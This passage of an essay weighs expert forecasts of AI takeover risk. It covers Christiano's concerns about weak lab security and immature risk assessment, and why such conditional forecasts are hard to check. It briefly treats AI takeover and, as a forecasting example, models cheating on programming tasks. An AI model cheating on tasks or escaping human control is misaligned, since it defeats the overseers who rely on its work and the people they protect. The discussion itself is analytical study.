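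Christiano's reasons are more useful here than his numbers, because most of them concern problems that could be fixed with time. He thinks that if the leading companies held back a dangerous system, their security would be too weak to stop someone from stealing it or the methods behind it. He also doubts that their methods of assessing risk are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano expects fixing security to take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until security is fixed. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

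Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. If superintelligence arrived within a year, he told Patel, "lots of things are going to go wrong". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano could have described nearly the same dangers in 2016. So the nearer date has probably made Christiano more alarmed because it brings forward a danger he already believed in and leaves too little time for repairs he thinks are possible.

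### Why nobody can check these forecasts

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone. Forecasts that depend on the date of arrival are even harder to check. AGI did not arrive before 2025, so nobody will ever know whether the 87% median for that period was sensible. AGI will arrive in at most one of the other four periods.

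A single outcome could still be evidence about the general level of risk. If AGI arrives in 2028 and no catastrophe follows, that would strongly favour Pope's forecast over Kokotajlo's, since Pope gave that outcome a 94% chance and Kokotajlo gave it only 10%. But it would not show what would have happened if AGI had arrived in 2050, so it could not establish whether early arrival makes catastrophe more likely.

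Forecasters give lower estimates of risk for late dates because they expect more safety research, more warnings and better-prepared institutions, so their agreement is not separate evidence that time helps. Someone who has already weighed those arguments, and then becomes more confident because 30 of 31 people agree, is partly counting the same reasons twice. The forecasts are better evidence of how large informed people think the effect is, and of how much they disagree about its size.

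AI may eventually make better forecasts of this kind. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Forecasters, human or AI, could build a track record on smaller questions that can be answered quickly. For example, they could predict how often a company's next model will cheat on programming tasks if the company spends three more months on alignment before releasing it, and how often if it doesn't. Only one of the two forecasts could be checked for each model, but companies release many models, and some companies delay while others don't. A few dozen releases would be enough to compare the accuracy of different forecasters' conditional forecasts.
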